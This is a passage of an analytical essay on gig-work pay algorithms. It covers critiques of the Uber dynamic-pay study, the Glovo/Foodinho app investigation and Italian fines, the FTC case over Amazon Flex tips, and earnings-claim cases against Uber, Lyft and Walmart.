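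The 38% is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers adjusted hourly pay for inflation, but they do not say that they adjusted the surplus, and British prices rose steeply between the two periods. Even a flat 25% commission would have brought in more pounds an hour as fares went up. The first period also includes the pandemic lockdowns, when trip patterns were unusual. Uber's share of the total passengers paid would avoid most of these problems, but the paper doesn't report it.

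#### Whether higher fares pay drivers less

Reuben Binns, who led the study, said in the university's announcement that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The paper also concludes that drivers are worse off when they choose higher-value fares. The graph behind this claim groups trips by the percentage of the fare that Uber takes. In groups where that percentage is higher, passengers pay more per minute and drivers earn less.

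Grouping trips by the split can produce this result even when drivers earn the same on high fares as on low ones. Take four trips of equal length:

| Passenger pays | Driver receives | Uber's share |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £18 | 10% |
| £20 | £12 | 40% |
| £30 | £18 | 40% |
| £30 | £12 | 60% |

Drivers average £15 on both the £20 trips and the £30 trips, so their average pay doesn't rise with the fare. But when the trips are grouped by Uber's share, from 10% up to 60%, the average fare rises from £20 to £25 to £30 while the driver's average pay falls from £18 to £15 to £12. Uber pays drivers little on some trips and charges passengers a lot on others, and its share is largest on the trips where it does both.

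The researchers would have to group trips by fare to find out whether expensive trips pay drivers less. The example does support the other half of their finding, since Uber's share averages 25% on the £20 trips and 50% on the £30 trips. When Uber charges passengers more, drivers no longer automatically get part of the increase, as they did under a fixed commission.

#### What drivers could see

When Uber introduced dynamic pay in Britain, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports. It also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024, it began showing each driver the average share it took each week, but not its share of each fare. A driver therefore could not check whether Uber was taking a larger share of her best fares.

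Uber calculates this weekly figure differently from the study. Suppose it prices a trip at £20, gives the passenger £4 off and pays the driver £14. Binns and colleagues count £6, or 30%, as Uber's share, because they reason that £20 is what Uber really thinks the trip is worth. Uber subtracts the discount and counts only £2. Uber's method is better for working out who ended up with the passenger's money, because nobody paid the £4. But it makes the weekly statement harder to follow. Hassan, a driver interviewed for the TUC report, described a statement that listed 30% for Uber, 5% for fees and 3% for a promotion to the rider. By his own records, he used to keep 75% of his fares and now usually keeps 60% to 66%.

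### Whether pay became unpredictable

Drivers told the researchers that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained linear regression models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year. The models used more than 60 variables, including distance, duration, time of day and whether the trip involved an airport. A prediction score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average payment every time, and a negative score is worse than that guess.

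| Model trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.837 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.023 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.886 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.833 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.787 |

The model trained on 2022 data failed completely to predict pay in 2023, when dynamic pay arrived. But the model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 slightly better than the 2021 model had predicted 2022, which would have been impossible if dynamic pay had made payments random. The test therefore shows a break in 2023, after which pay followed a new pattern that experienced drivers could in principle learn. Binns and colleagues make this point, adding that the change would have been very disruptive in the meantime. The TUC instead takes the 2023 failure to mean that "predictability collapsed" and that workers could no longer anticipate their pay.

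Even the break may be smaller than it looks. The researchers write that data from before 2022 were consistently poor at predicting pay in 2023 and 2024, but their results include several exceptions. A model trained on data from 2019, when Uber still took a fixed commission, predicted 2024 pay almost as well as one trained on 2023 data. Much of what drivers knew about how distance and time affect pay therefore seems to have remained useful.

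A score of −54 also means that the squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. A change in pay could cause errors that large. So could a change in the meaning of one of the 60 variables, because a linear model can make absurd predictions when a column no longer contains what it did in training. Uber had altered at least one column in February 2022 and restored it in February 2023. The paper does not list every variable, so a reader can't tell whether this affected the result.

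Drivers may also be right to find their pay erratic even when a model scores highly. A model can get a high score mostly by distinguishing long trips from short ones, which is easy. Kola, a London driver in the TUC report, said that five miles sometimes paid £7 and sometimes £11. If payments have a standard deviation of £10, a model that scores 0.89 is still typically off by about £3.30, which is enough to leave that difference unexplained.

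The models also start from a trip that has already happened, and none of them tests how much a driver's income for the same hours varies from week to week. A driver planning her week needs to know how many trips she will get and how long she will wait between them. Mohammed, who drives in Lincoln, told the TUC that his income for the same hours differed by hundreds of pounds from one week to the next.

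### Other causes and Uber's reply

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pay on hourly pay, waiting time or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, and drivers may have changed how they worked in response to the new system. No part of Britain kept the old commission to serve as a comparison. The researchers can, however, attribute the variation in Uber's share from trip to trip to the new pay system, because that share could not vary under a fixed commission.

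The drivers had also volunteered. They were 258 of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation are more likely to have had problems with Uber. About 58% of the volunteers were under 40, compared with 32% of licensed private hire drivers in London and 52% in an earlier study that used Uber's own records. Comparing the same 114 people with themselves over time controls for any lasting difference between volunteers and other drivers, but not for bias that arises if people volunteered because their pay had just fallen. The figures on Uber's share are less vulnerable to this bias, since drivers could not see what passengers had paid and so were unlikely to have signed up because of Uber's share.

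Worker Info Exchange wants a ban on dynamic pay, so it has an interest in what the records show. A related foundation has filed a collective claim against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, as Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The researchers have published their code and data, so anyone, including Uber, can check the calculations. Worker Info Exchange's own estimate that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year, which TaxiPoint reported alongside the study, deserves less trust. It assumes that Uber's commission rose from 20% to 30%, which is the organisation's estimate of the worldwide change, but the average in the British records stayed at 25%.

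Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures and called some of the claims "totally false". It pointed out that British drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the same period a year earlier, and that they see what a trip will pay before they accept it. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer. Seeing the pay in advance helps drivers decide whether to take a trip, but it doesn't show how much of the fare Uber keeps. Uber has the records of every driver in the country and could settle the main dispute by publishing average hourly pay with waiting time included. Neither the BBC nor TaxiPoint quotes such a figure from the company.

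### Personalised pay

The study did not test whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers. But the TUC cites it as evidence of a "personalised take" and attributes the gap between drivers who gained and those who lost to what appear to be personalised decisions. Any new formula that treated different kinds of trip differently would have left some drivers better off and others worse off, as happened among Shipt workers.

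Binns and colleagues compared drivers whose hourly pay fell with those whose pay held steady or rose. The second group tended to accept a slightly larger share of the jobs they were offered. This doesn't refute Dubal's theory, which predicts that readiness to accept will bring a driver lower offers, though it appears to conflict with it. Drivers who accept more jobs spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay even if each job pays less. They may also accept more jobs because their offers are better.

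The paper's strongest hint of personalisation is a statement by Uber's chief executive, who told investors on a call in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He also spoke of targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and past behaviour. He was clearly describing how Uber chooses which trips to send to which drivers, but it is less clear whether he also meant paying two drivers differently for the same trip. Uber has since said that it does not personalise drivers' fares.

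The TUC's interviews with eight Uber drivers and three food couriers show what workers believe about this and how they respond. A courier in the Midlands was convinced that the apps learned from his choices, and that if he kept accepting £3 jobs he would always be offered £3. Mehmet, the London driver, suspected a cap on his earnings because he made about the same however long he worked. Mohammed had noticed that a driver two minutes from a passenger might be offered £3.90 for a trip while he, further away, was offered £7, so he had started waiting further out to get the higher price, although it meant driving two or three times as many miles. The distance to the pickup is enough to explain the difference. The courier's experience may also have an ordinary explanation, if £3 was the going rate for a short delivery.

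Several of the eleven also said they worked longer as pay fell. Khurram, another London driver, had gone from ten hours a day to twelve, and Vladimir said he had always made up for Uber's cuts by driving longer. This differs from the daily earnings target that economists looked for among taxi drivers. A driver with rent to pay has to respond to a lasting pay cut somehow, whether or not he would go home early on a good day. Mohammed's account is closer to what critics mean by manipulation. He described staying out for "one more hour" in the hope of a surge and checking the app at home in case one had started. But eleven people, whose stories came through Worker Info Exchange and university researchers, cannot show how common this is.

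To test whether refusing low offers leads to better ones, researchers would need to know how many offers each driver accepted, which Uber's files include. They would also need pairs of drivers who had different acceptance rates but were near the same place at the same time. With one participant for every 390 drivers, such pairs will be rare. Recruiting a few hundred drivers from a single town would yield many more of them than recruiting the same number across the country.

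## The Foodinho courier app in Italy

A data request only works if the company hands over what it holds. The delivery company Glovo deleted an Italian courier's account the day after a strike and blamed an unspecified technical error. When the courier's lawyer asked for the data, Glovo replied that it had kept only contract and registration details. *Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024) describes how a small group of researchers then ran Glovo's courier app on their own device and recorded what it did.

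Researchers found that Foodinho tracked couriers' locations outside working hours and gave them a rating they could not see. Italy's data protection authority later inspected the company's systems, so what the researchers inferred from outside can be compared with what the databases contained.

### How the score puts pressure on couriers

Glovo is a Spanish company that operates in Italy through a subsidiary, Foodinho. Couriers there book their shifts in advance, in blocks called slots, and an "excellence score" affects how early they can book. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the data protection authority, quotes the explanation that Foodinho gave inspectors in early 2023. The score runs from 0 to 5 and has four components, all based on the last 28 days on which the courier used the app. Recent days count for more, and the weights differ between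 cities. In Florence they were:

| Component | Weight | What raises or lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 45% | Number of orders delivered |
| Customer rating | 33% | Feedback from customers |
| High-demand slots | 17% | Time worked in the week's six busiest hours, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner |
| No-shows | 5% | Booked slots for which the courier never checked in |

Couriers compete for points, because Foodinho rescales each component of the score so that the lowest value in the city becomes 0 and the highest becomes 5. If customer ratings in a city range from 4 to 5, a courier rated 4.6 gets 3 points and one rated 4.8 gets 4. That 0.2 difference in rating changes the overall score by a third of a point. Never working weekend dinners can lower a courier's score by up to 0.85 points. Missed slots lower it by at most 0.25, and couriers can avoid that by cancelling at least a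 minute before the slot starts.

Booking opens on Mondays and Thursdays. Fabio Pace, a representative of the NIdiL CGIL union in Palermo, told Valmassoi in an interview for *Gig Economy Project* that couriers with high scores could book from 10 a.m., while everyone else had to wait until 4 p.m., when the calendar was already quite full. A low score therefore tends to stay low, because a courier who books late gets fewer or quieter slots, delivers fewer orders and falls behind on the component that counts most toward the score.

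Pace also complained that one exceptionally busy courier could distort the scale for everyone else. If couriers in a city deliver between 20 and 220 orders, a courier with 120 gets 2.5 points for contribution. If a newcomer then delivers 420, the same 120 orders are worth 1.25. But all the other couriers' points shrink too, so the newcomer may push each of them down by only one place. The harm would be greater if couriers needed a fixed score to book early, and Pace did not specify whether they did.

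The link between the score and individual orders is weaker. Foodinho told inspectors that its software assigns orders based on factors such as the pickup and delivery points, the courier's vehicle, the phone's battery level and the cash the courier is carrying. Pace wrote that the score governs how tasks are allocated, but Foodinho did not list it among these factors, so it may affect orders mainly by determining who gets a shift. Passing an order to someone else did not lower the score, according to Foodinho, but the courier could lose the guaranteed pay for that slot.

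The score is stronger than a nudge because it changes what a courier can earn. It is also fairly open, since couriers can look it up in the app. Foodinho maintained that couriers decide "in full autonomy" whether and when to work. They can skip every Saturday dinner shift, but they then get a worse choice of shifts later. Nobody has measured how many couriers change their hours because of the score. The nearest evidence comes from other platforms. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*.

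### What the researchers saw leaving the phone

Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori carried out the investigation with Tracking Exposed, a group that became Reversing Works in 2023. Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* traces the project to 2019, when Glovo suspended several couriers in Turin after a march or strike. The researchers suspected surveillance and retaliation, but they could not study the app through a deleted account or recreate the conditions in which a courier had lost an account. So they found a volunteer with a working account, installed the app on a clean Android device and left it running for 48 hours without touching it.

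They examined the app in three ways. They read its code to see which permissions it requested and which other companies' software it contained. Code shows what an app can do but not whether or when it does it, so they logged each time the running app asked the device for its location. They also analysed its network traffic, the messages passing between the device and outside servers. These messages are normally encrypted, so the team set up the device to let them read the contents. Unlike the 2015 audit of Uber, which imitated a passenger app's messages to collect prices, this team recorded what a real courier's app sent about the courier.

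In July 2021, the log recorded the app reading the device's location at 1:58 in the morning, when the volunteer was not working. The log did not show whether anyone received the location, but the device's traffic showed that it was sending its coordinates to Braze, a company that Foodinho used to send messages to couriers. In September 2022, the team also found coordinates being sent to mParticle, a company that combines data about users from different sources. At first, mParticle's software would not connect to the test set-up, so the researchers could not read its messages until they found a workaround.

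AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported that Glovo's privacy policy mentioned neither company. The companies were also receiving personal details such as the courier's phone number and email address.

The traffic to Glovo's own servers contained the courier's name, contact details and a field called "rating" with the value 4.5. The rating matched neither the excellence score nor anything else in the app's interface or documentation. Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues called it a hidden score in *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (2023).

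The team repeated the analysis in September 2022 and July 2023 with similar results. Glovo released a new version of the app about once a week, so the results are unlikely to have come from a single faulty version. But the team examined only one courier's account at a time and could not see what Glovo's servers did with the data. The evidence showed that a rating existed, but not whether the number differed between couriers, who or what had calculated it, or whether it affected anyone's work.

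AlgorithmWatch went further, writing that the score "was active and rated the courier's performance" and that Glovo possibly based important decisions on it. Glovo declined to comment. The suspicion was reasonable because the company ranks couriers and had attached an undocumented rating to one of them, but the traffic did not confirm it.

### What the hidden rating turned out to be

Inspectors from the authority visited Foodinho on 26 and 27 July 2023. The company first said it did not know what the rating meant. After the inspectors had looked through its databases, it explained that the field was left over from an older version of the app. The company said it had stopped using the field in 2021, and that the system had since given every courier a default value of 4.5. When the inspectors queried the system themselves, they also got 4.5.

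The explanation is credible because a score based on recent feedback would probably not have stayed at exactly the number the researchers had seen two years earlier. If it is right, the hidden rating could not have favoured one courier over another. Foodinho removed the rating in January 2024.

The inspectors also found a database of ratings that the researchers could not have seen from a phone. The system calculated these ratings, which ranged from 0 to 1, from users' feedback, including for couriers in Italy. Foodinho said that it used them only in countries where couriers log on without booking slots, but that the system generated them for Italian couriers anyway. Garante Privacy also records a statement from the inspection that "the rating" was one of the inputs to the excellence score. This seems to conflict with Foodinho's claim that it did not use the 0 to 1 ratings in Italy, unless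 the speaker meant the customer rating that couriers already knew about.

Foodinho's software listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" among the possible reasons for blocking a courier. Foodinho said it never used either reason in Italy and that they were listed because Glovo supplied the same software to all its subsidiaries. It removed both in February 2024. If Foodinho's account is right, the list doesn't show that it punished couriers for low scores or refused orders. To check that account, an investigator would need the recorded reason for each block. The authority counted 53,861 blocked accounts and 6,369 deactivated ones in 2022 alone.

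The findings about location withstood scrutiny better. The authority established that the app used GPS in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the courier had not opened it. Foodinho blamed the Google Maps software inside the app and a bug from 2021. It acknowledged that its systems received off-shift locations but said it did not use them. Its privacy notice had told couriers that it would receive their location only during their delivery hours.

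Inspectors also confirmed that the app sent couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers to Braze, and their ID numbers to mParticle. Foodinho admitted technical errors but argued that the recipients were contracted suppliers, not unauthorised outsiders.

Braze sent couriers service notices and promotions, such as a message that they could earn more by booking a slot on a particular day. Foodinho said that mParticle helped it send "the right communication to the right recipient", and gave the harmless example of offering a bicycle-only delivery only to couriers with bicycles. The same tools could also be used to select couriers by how they had responded to earlier promotions. Nothing in the traffic or in Foodinho's statements shows that they were used this way. To find out, an investigator would need the rules for choosing who received each message.

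### The two fines

Digital Freedom Fund paid €44,500 towards the legal work on the complaint and lists the case as won. But the researchers' evidence contributed only to the second of the authority's two fines, because the authority issued the first in June 2021, before the researchers recorded the app's traffic.

That first fine, of €2.6 million, followed an inspection in July 2019. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, Foodinho had not told couriers that it scored them automatically, or meaningfully explained how the scoring worked. It had also kept data for too long, let too many staff see it and failed to assess the risks of its system. The authority treated both the excellence score and Jarvis, the software that assigned orders, as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the GDPR. It accepted that Foodinho needed these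 systems to carry out its contracts with couriers, but found that the company had not provided the human review and the right to contest decisions that Article 22 requires in such cases.

A Milan court annulled the fine in April 2022. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the 2021 order is now final.

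The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a courier for Foodinho, died following a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. Two days later, his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it for breaking the terms and conditions. Foodinho called this human error. The authority disagreed because, although an employee had closed the account by hand, the system sent the same message whenever an account's status changed, whatever the reason.

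The researchers sent the authority an informal warning in 2022, but it rejected their data as too old. In 2023 they collected new evidence and wrote a technical report that the authority could check quickly. The authority received a report about the app on 7 July and sent inspectors to the company less than three weeks later.

In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of over 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound (2024). The breaches included the misleading deactivation messages and privacy notices that were incomplete and contradicted one another. One notice denied that Foodinho created profiles or made automated decisions. EDRi's *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights* lists further grounds: the ranking of couriers for shifts and the handling of dismissals under Article 22, facial recognition, tracking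 outside working hours, and sharing data with undisclosed companies. It credits Reversing Works with uncovering the tracking and the data sharing. Neither EDRi nor Digital Freedom Fund mentions an appeal against this fine.

Foodinho had argued that the score was not fully automated because staff often intervened, for example by adding places to a time slot. Adding places would let more couriers work, but it would not change anyone's score or place in the queue, so a courier with an unfair rating would still need a person to review the rating.

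### What the courts in Bologna and Palermo ordered

A court in Bologna had already ruled in 2020 that a similar system at Deliveroo, another delivery company, was unlawful. The system reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Safak and Farrar of Worker Info Exchange describe the ruling as a finding that the rating system discriminated against workers. Because the system treated all absences alike, it penalised strikers without needing to identify them. A researcher looking in the software for a rule against strikers might therefore find nothing. A better test would compare couriers' access to shifts before and after a strike.

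As Foodinho describes it, its score would penalise a planned strike less than an accident on the way to work, because a striking courier can cancel just before the shift begins, while a courier who has an accident may have no chance to cancel.

In Palermo, three unions obtained information by suing Glovo under an Italian law against anti-union conduct, rather than through individual access requests. On 20 June 2023, the court ordered Glovo to disclose how its algorithm allocated work. According to Pace, Glovo gave the unions its policy on algorithmic management a couple of days later. The policy described the early booking for high scorers and what went into the score.

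Pace said that the union already knew most of this from couriers, but needed the company to confirm it openly. He also listed average delivery time as a component of the score, but it is not among the four components that Foodinho described to the inspectors. Researchers would have to compare couriers' scores with their delivery records to resolve this discrepancy, since a policy document only records how the company says the system works.

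The union also found that the same courier had earned different amounts for the same delivery on different days. Glovo could apply pay multipliers at its discretion, and Pace said these could vary by courier and by hour. But when asked about personalised pay, he said the union had not specifically established it, and a change in demand between the two days could also explain the difference.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

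The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, people are presumed to be employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms address several of the problems found at Foodinho.

Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them. Under Article 9, this includes the main factors the systems use and their relative importance, so Foodinho would have to disclose weights like those in Florence even if no inspector asked. Workers can also demand an explanation of automated decisions and have a person review significant ones, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

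Workers' representatives also gain a right to information about these systems. The unions in Palermo had to go to court to learn how Glovo's system worked. Platforms must consult the representatives before changing the systems, and must provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another and organise.

The Directive bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, as Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Article 7 also bans using private conversations, predicting whether someone will join a union or strike, and collecting personal data while a person is neither working nor offering to work. The last ban would cover the location reading at 1:58 a.m., whether or not the company used it.

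The Directive does not ban scores like Foodinho's. Article 12 forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on employed platform workers, but courts will have to decide how much pressure a shift ranking may exert. The rules also do not require anyone outside the company to test whether its explanation is true. Proving that Foodinho's privacy notices had been wrong about location tracking for years took a modified device and an inspection.

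Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 member states to meet the deadline. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported this the next day, along with unions' warnings that other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, according to Haász, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law. On the eve of the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late.

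Italy's couriers are therefore among the first who can claim these rights. Spain, where Glovo is based, missed the deadline. But AlgorithmWatch reported that Glovo had supposedly already dropped the excellence score there to comply with an earlier Spanish law on delivery riders.

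## Amazon Flex and the tips that replaced base pay

Italy's inspectors could query Foodinho's databases, but databases rarely show what managers intended a system to do. In its case against Amazon over Amazon Flex, the FTC also obtained employees' emails. Flex, a US service launched in 2015, uses independent contractors who deliver orders in their own cars. The FTC alleged that from late 2016 to August 2019, Amazon used customers' tips to cover part of the pay it had promised these drivers.

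### The promise and the formula

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Amazon advertised $18 to $25 an hour and separately promised drivers 100% of their tips. It told drivers on its website that they could "make more" on deliveries eligible for tips, and told customers on the tip screen that "100% of tips are passed on to your courier". At first Amazon paid at least $18 an hour plus tips, as promised, and showed drivers how much customers had tipped.

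In late 2016 Amazon began introducing "variable base pay", one area at a time. Software set each area's base rate using data on average tips there, and the rate was often below $18 an hour. Drivers work in blocks of one to four hours, and Amazon offered a pay range for each block that was eligible for customer tips. It treated the bottom of the range as a guaranteed minimum and now counted tips towards it.

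Suppose Amazon offers $40 to $55 for a two-hour block, and its base rate is $15 an hour, or $30 for the block. Under the promise, the driver receives $40 plus her tips. Under the new formula, she receives $30 plus her tips, or $40 if that is more.

| Customers tip | Promised total | Actual total | Amazon pays | Tips the driver would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $5 | $45 | $40 | $35 | $0 |
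| $10 | $50 | $40 | $30 | $0 |
| $20 | $60 | $50 | $30 | $10 |

The driver loses the first $10 of her tips on every block. But tips vary, so no single total looks wrong. She will probably take $40 to mean that nobody tipped and $50 to mean that customers left her $10, and both totals fall within the range she accepted.

Each of those first ten dollars saves Amazon a dollar. In its "Get More Tip$ Project", the company also tested different default tips to find out which amounts brought in the most. The FTC does not date the experiments. If any took place under variable base pay, a nudge that led customers to tip drivers more would also have cut Amazon's costs.

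The base rate varied by location, sometimes within the same market, but nothing in the complaint suggests that it varied by driver.

### What drivers worked out for themselves

Amazon did not announce the change. It stopped showing tips separately and reported each driver's earnings as a lump sum. An offer screen reproduced by the FTC shows "$38-$52" with "Includes tips" underneath, which a careful driver could have read to mean that tips counted towards the $38. But the FTC based its case on Amazon's other statements to drivers, which led them to expect tips on top of the hourly rate.

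In early 2018, drivers for Prime Now, Amazon's two-hour delivery service, noticed that their tips had dropped. The Los Angeles Times' *Where does a tip to an Amazon driver go?* (2019) describes the replies that four of them received from customer support. Support staff called the new system "variable base pay" and said that drivers still earned $18 to $25 an hour, including 100% of tips, but did not explain why pay had fallen.

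Two drivers then tested the system by ordering deliveries to their own homes. Jeff Lee ordered on a slow day, when he knew he would be the next driver out, and tipped himself about $12. His 90-minute shift had a minimum of $27, so he should have received at least $39. He got a little over $30, so Amazon had contributed at most about $18, or $12 an hour. If any other customer tipped him on that shift, Amazon contributed even less.

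Lee's test worked because he knew the one figure the app was hiding. The test was good evidence about a single shift, but it could not show how common the practice was or whether it was deliberate. The other driver, in Virginia, tipped himself $15.90 because the amount would stand out, but found no tips credited for that shift. When he complained, Amazon raised his pay to $50.11 without explaining why, which an outsider could easily have taken for a corrected mistake.

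The newspaper published these tests in February 2019, along with pay documents from five drivers. A source familiar with Amazon's practices told it that the company contributed $19 an hour on average, above the $18 minimum. That average is consistent with the drivers' accounts. If Amazon pays $26 an hour on one block and $12 on another, it averages $19, but tips still have to bring the second block up to $18.

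### What the emails added

On 23 May 2019 the FTC sent Amazon a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information and records. The resulting complaint describes Amazon employees discussing "what level of detail about earnings to show" drivers. They considered screens that separated tips from Amazon's contribution and screens that hid the difference, and Amazon chose the latter. One employee wrote that the company "did not want to communicate any pricing changes". Amazon also prepared standard replies to expected questions, including "Is Amazon taking our tips?" The FTC has also used compulsory demands on AI companies in 2026.

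By August 2018, Amazon employees were calling the matter "a huge PR risk". When a reporter asked in February 2019 whether tips covered the guaranteed pay, Amazon answered that its commitment to drivers had not changed. An employee acknowledged internally that the reporter was getting close to "the right question".

No outside test could have established that Amazon did this deliberately. When Chen and colleagues found that Uber was showing passengers different prices, the cause turned out to be a bug, and Lee's missing tips could have had a similar explanation. The emails make an accident very hard to believe. The discussion of the earnings screen is the best evidence of intent, because it shows Amazon choosing whether to tell drivers. The remark about public relations shows only that employees knew how the practice would look.

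Using company records, the FTC put the diverted tips at $61.7 million, nearly a third of all tips, so the total must have been about $200 million.

However, the FTC chose which emails to quote, and no court tested its account. Amazon settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* records that Amazon admitted the facts needed to establish jurisdiction but otherwise neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

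### What changed and what drivers got back

In August 2019 Amazon began showing tips separately and paying its minimum pay from its own funds. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* attributes this change to the agency's demand three months earlier. The timing supports that, because Amazon had kept using tips to cover base pay for months after the press report.

The new system was more honest but did not always pay more. Amazon told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that it would contribute at least $15 for each scheduled hour. In an hour without tips, a driver who received that minimum would earn $3 less than the $18 the hidden formula had guaranteed.

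The final order of June 2021 required Amazon to pay $61,710,583, the full amount of the diverted tips. That November the FTC (2021) returned over $58.5 million to drivers in 139,507 cheques and 1,621 PayPal payments. The average payment was $422, and the largest was $28,255. The FTC later sent another 19,478 cheques, worth over $2.3 million, to drivers who had lost $600 or more.

Amazon therefore gave up the money it had taken but paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot impose a penalty for a first deception of this kind. In *Joint Statement*, Slaughter and Phillips (2021), two FTC commissioners who disagreed more broadly about gig work, asked Congress for that power. Without penalties, a company that expects to be caught only some of the time can still profit from deception.

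The order bans misleading claims about pay and tips, but it does not ban Amazon from counting tips towards pay. Amazon must get a driver's express informed consent before it changes how much of her tips it counts this way. To check compliance, FTC staff may pose as customers without warning the company, much as Lee did.

### Advertised earnings at Uber and Lyft

The FTC's other main cases about ride-hail pay concern recruitment. In each, the agency compared an advertised figure with what drivers had earned.

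| Company and place | Advertised | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, New York | Median above $90,000 a year | $61,000 |
| Uber, San Francisco | Median above $74,000 a year | $53,000 |
| Lyft, New Jersey | Up to $34 an hour | $25 |
| Lyft, Boston | Up to $42 an hour | $33 |

The Uber figures come from the FTC's January 2017 announcement. Uber had named a specific statistic, so its claim was either true or false, and fewer than 10% of drivers in those two cities earned the advertised sums. The FTC (2017) also found that fewer than 10% of drivers in Boston and Philadelphia made an advertised $25 an hour. Uber paid $20 million to settle these charges and others about misleading car-finance offers, without admitting or denying the allegations. The court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2017) required Uber to have evidence for future earnings claims.

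Lyft's claims were harder to judge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), filed after a referral from the FTC, alleges that Lyft took its figures from the 80th percentile of hourly earnings in each region and included tips without telling readers. An internal analysis found that ads showing hourly earnings brought in 24% more potential recruits, so the figures probably influenced people, though accurate figures might have drawn some of them too.

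Ferguson (2024), who has since become the FTC's chair, dissented on this charge in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He argued that "up to" means a ceiling and that a result one driver in five achieves is not a fluke. An ambitious driver may reasonably want to know what the better-paid drivers make. He has a point about "up to", but some of Lyft's job-board ads left the phrase out and listed the compensation as $41.00. The one-in-five figure is also less clear than both sides assume. Lyft seems to have ranked drivers' earnings for individual days, so more than a fifth of drivers may have reached the advertised rate on a good day, while fewer averaged it.

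Ferguson agreed that Lyft's "earnings guarantees" were deceptive. A new driver might see an offer of $2,200 for 140 rides in her first month. If she completed the rides and earned $2,000, Lyft paid her the missing $200, and if she earned $2,200 or more, it paid nothing extra. Many drivers thought the whole sum was a bonus. Lyft received tens of thousands of complaints, and it noted in an internal document that a $2,000 guarantee might look more attractive to applicants than a $200 bonus. In late 2021 Lyft tested clearer ads with a worked example and then adopted them, but it still received thousands of complaints each month.

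Lyft paid a $2.1 million penalty. The FTC could seek one because in October 2021 it had formally warned Lyft about misleading earnings claims, although Ferguson disputed that the legal conditions were met. The settlement requires Lyft, among other things, to base pay claims on typical earnings and leave tips out of hourly figures. Lyft (2024) said it neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### Walmart's shrinking offers

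The largest recent case concerns offers to people already doing the work. In February 2026 Walmart agreed to a $100 million judgment over Spark Driver, its delivery service. The FTC and 11 states alleged that Walmart showed drivers tips it had not preauthorised on the customer's card, so a driver could finish the job and find that the charge had failed. Walmart also cut pay when it removed orders from a multi-stop trip, and sometimes told drivers only after they had finished.

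A Spark driver who kept a screenshot of her offer could compare it with her payment, but this check would not have helped a Flex driver, whose payment matched the offer. The evidence of intent also looks different in the Spark case. The FTC (2026) says Walmart "knew, or should have known" that drivers would not receive some of the tips, which can describe carelessness as well as a plan.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *FTC and States Reach $100 Million Multistate with Walmart for Deceiving Drivers* (2026) lists the $100 million as $89 million in restitution and $11 million in penalties for the states. Walmart must also set up a programme to verify that drivers receive the pay and tips it promised.

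### Why a truthful prompt escapes

Under the FTC's test for deception, which Ferguson sets out, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead someone who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect that person's decision. The test doesn't require intent, so the FTC could have won its case against Amazon without the most damaging emails.

A company can also intend to exploit a weakness without deceiving anyone. Uber told Josh Streeter that he was $10 short of $330, which was true if the sum was right. The FTC could argue that Uber misled him by leaving something out, such as how little he was likely to earn in the next hour, but it would have to show that a reasonable driver would draw a false conclusion from the omission. A tired driver who understood the prompt but gave in to it would not have been deceived.

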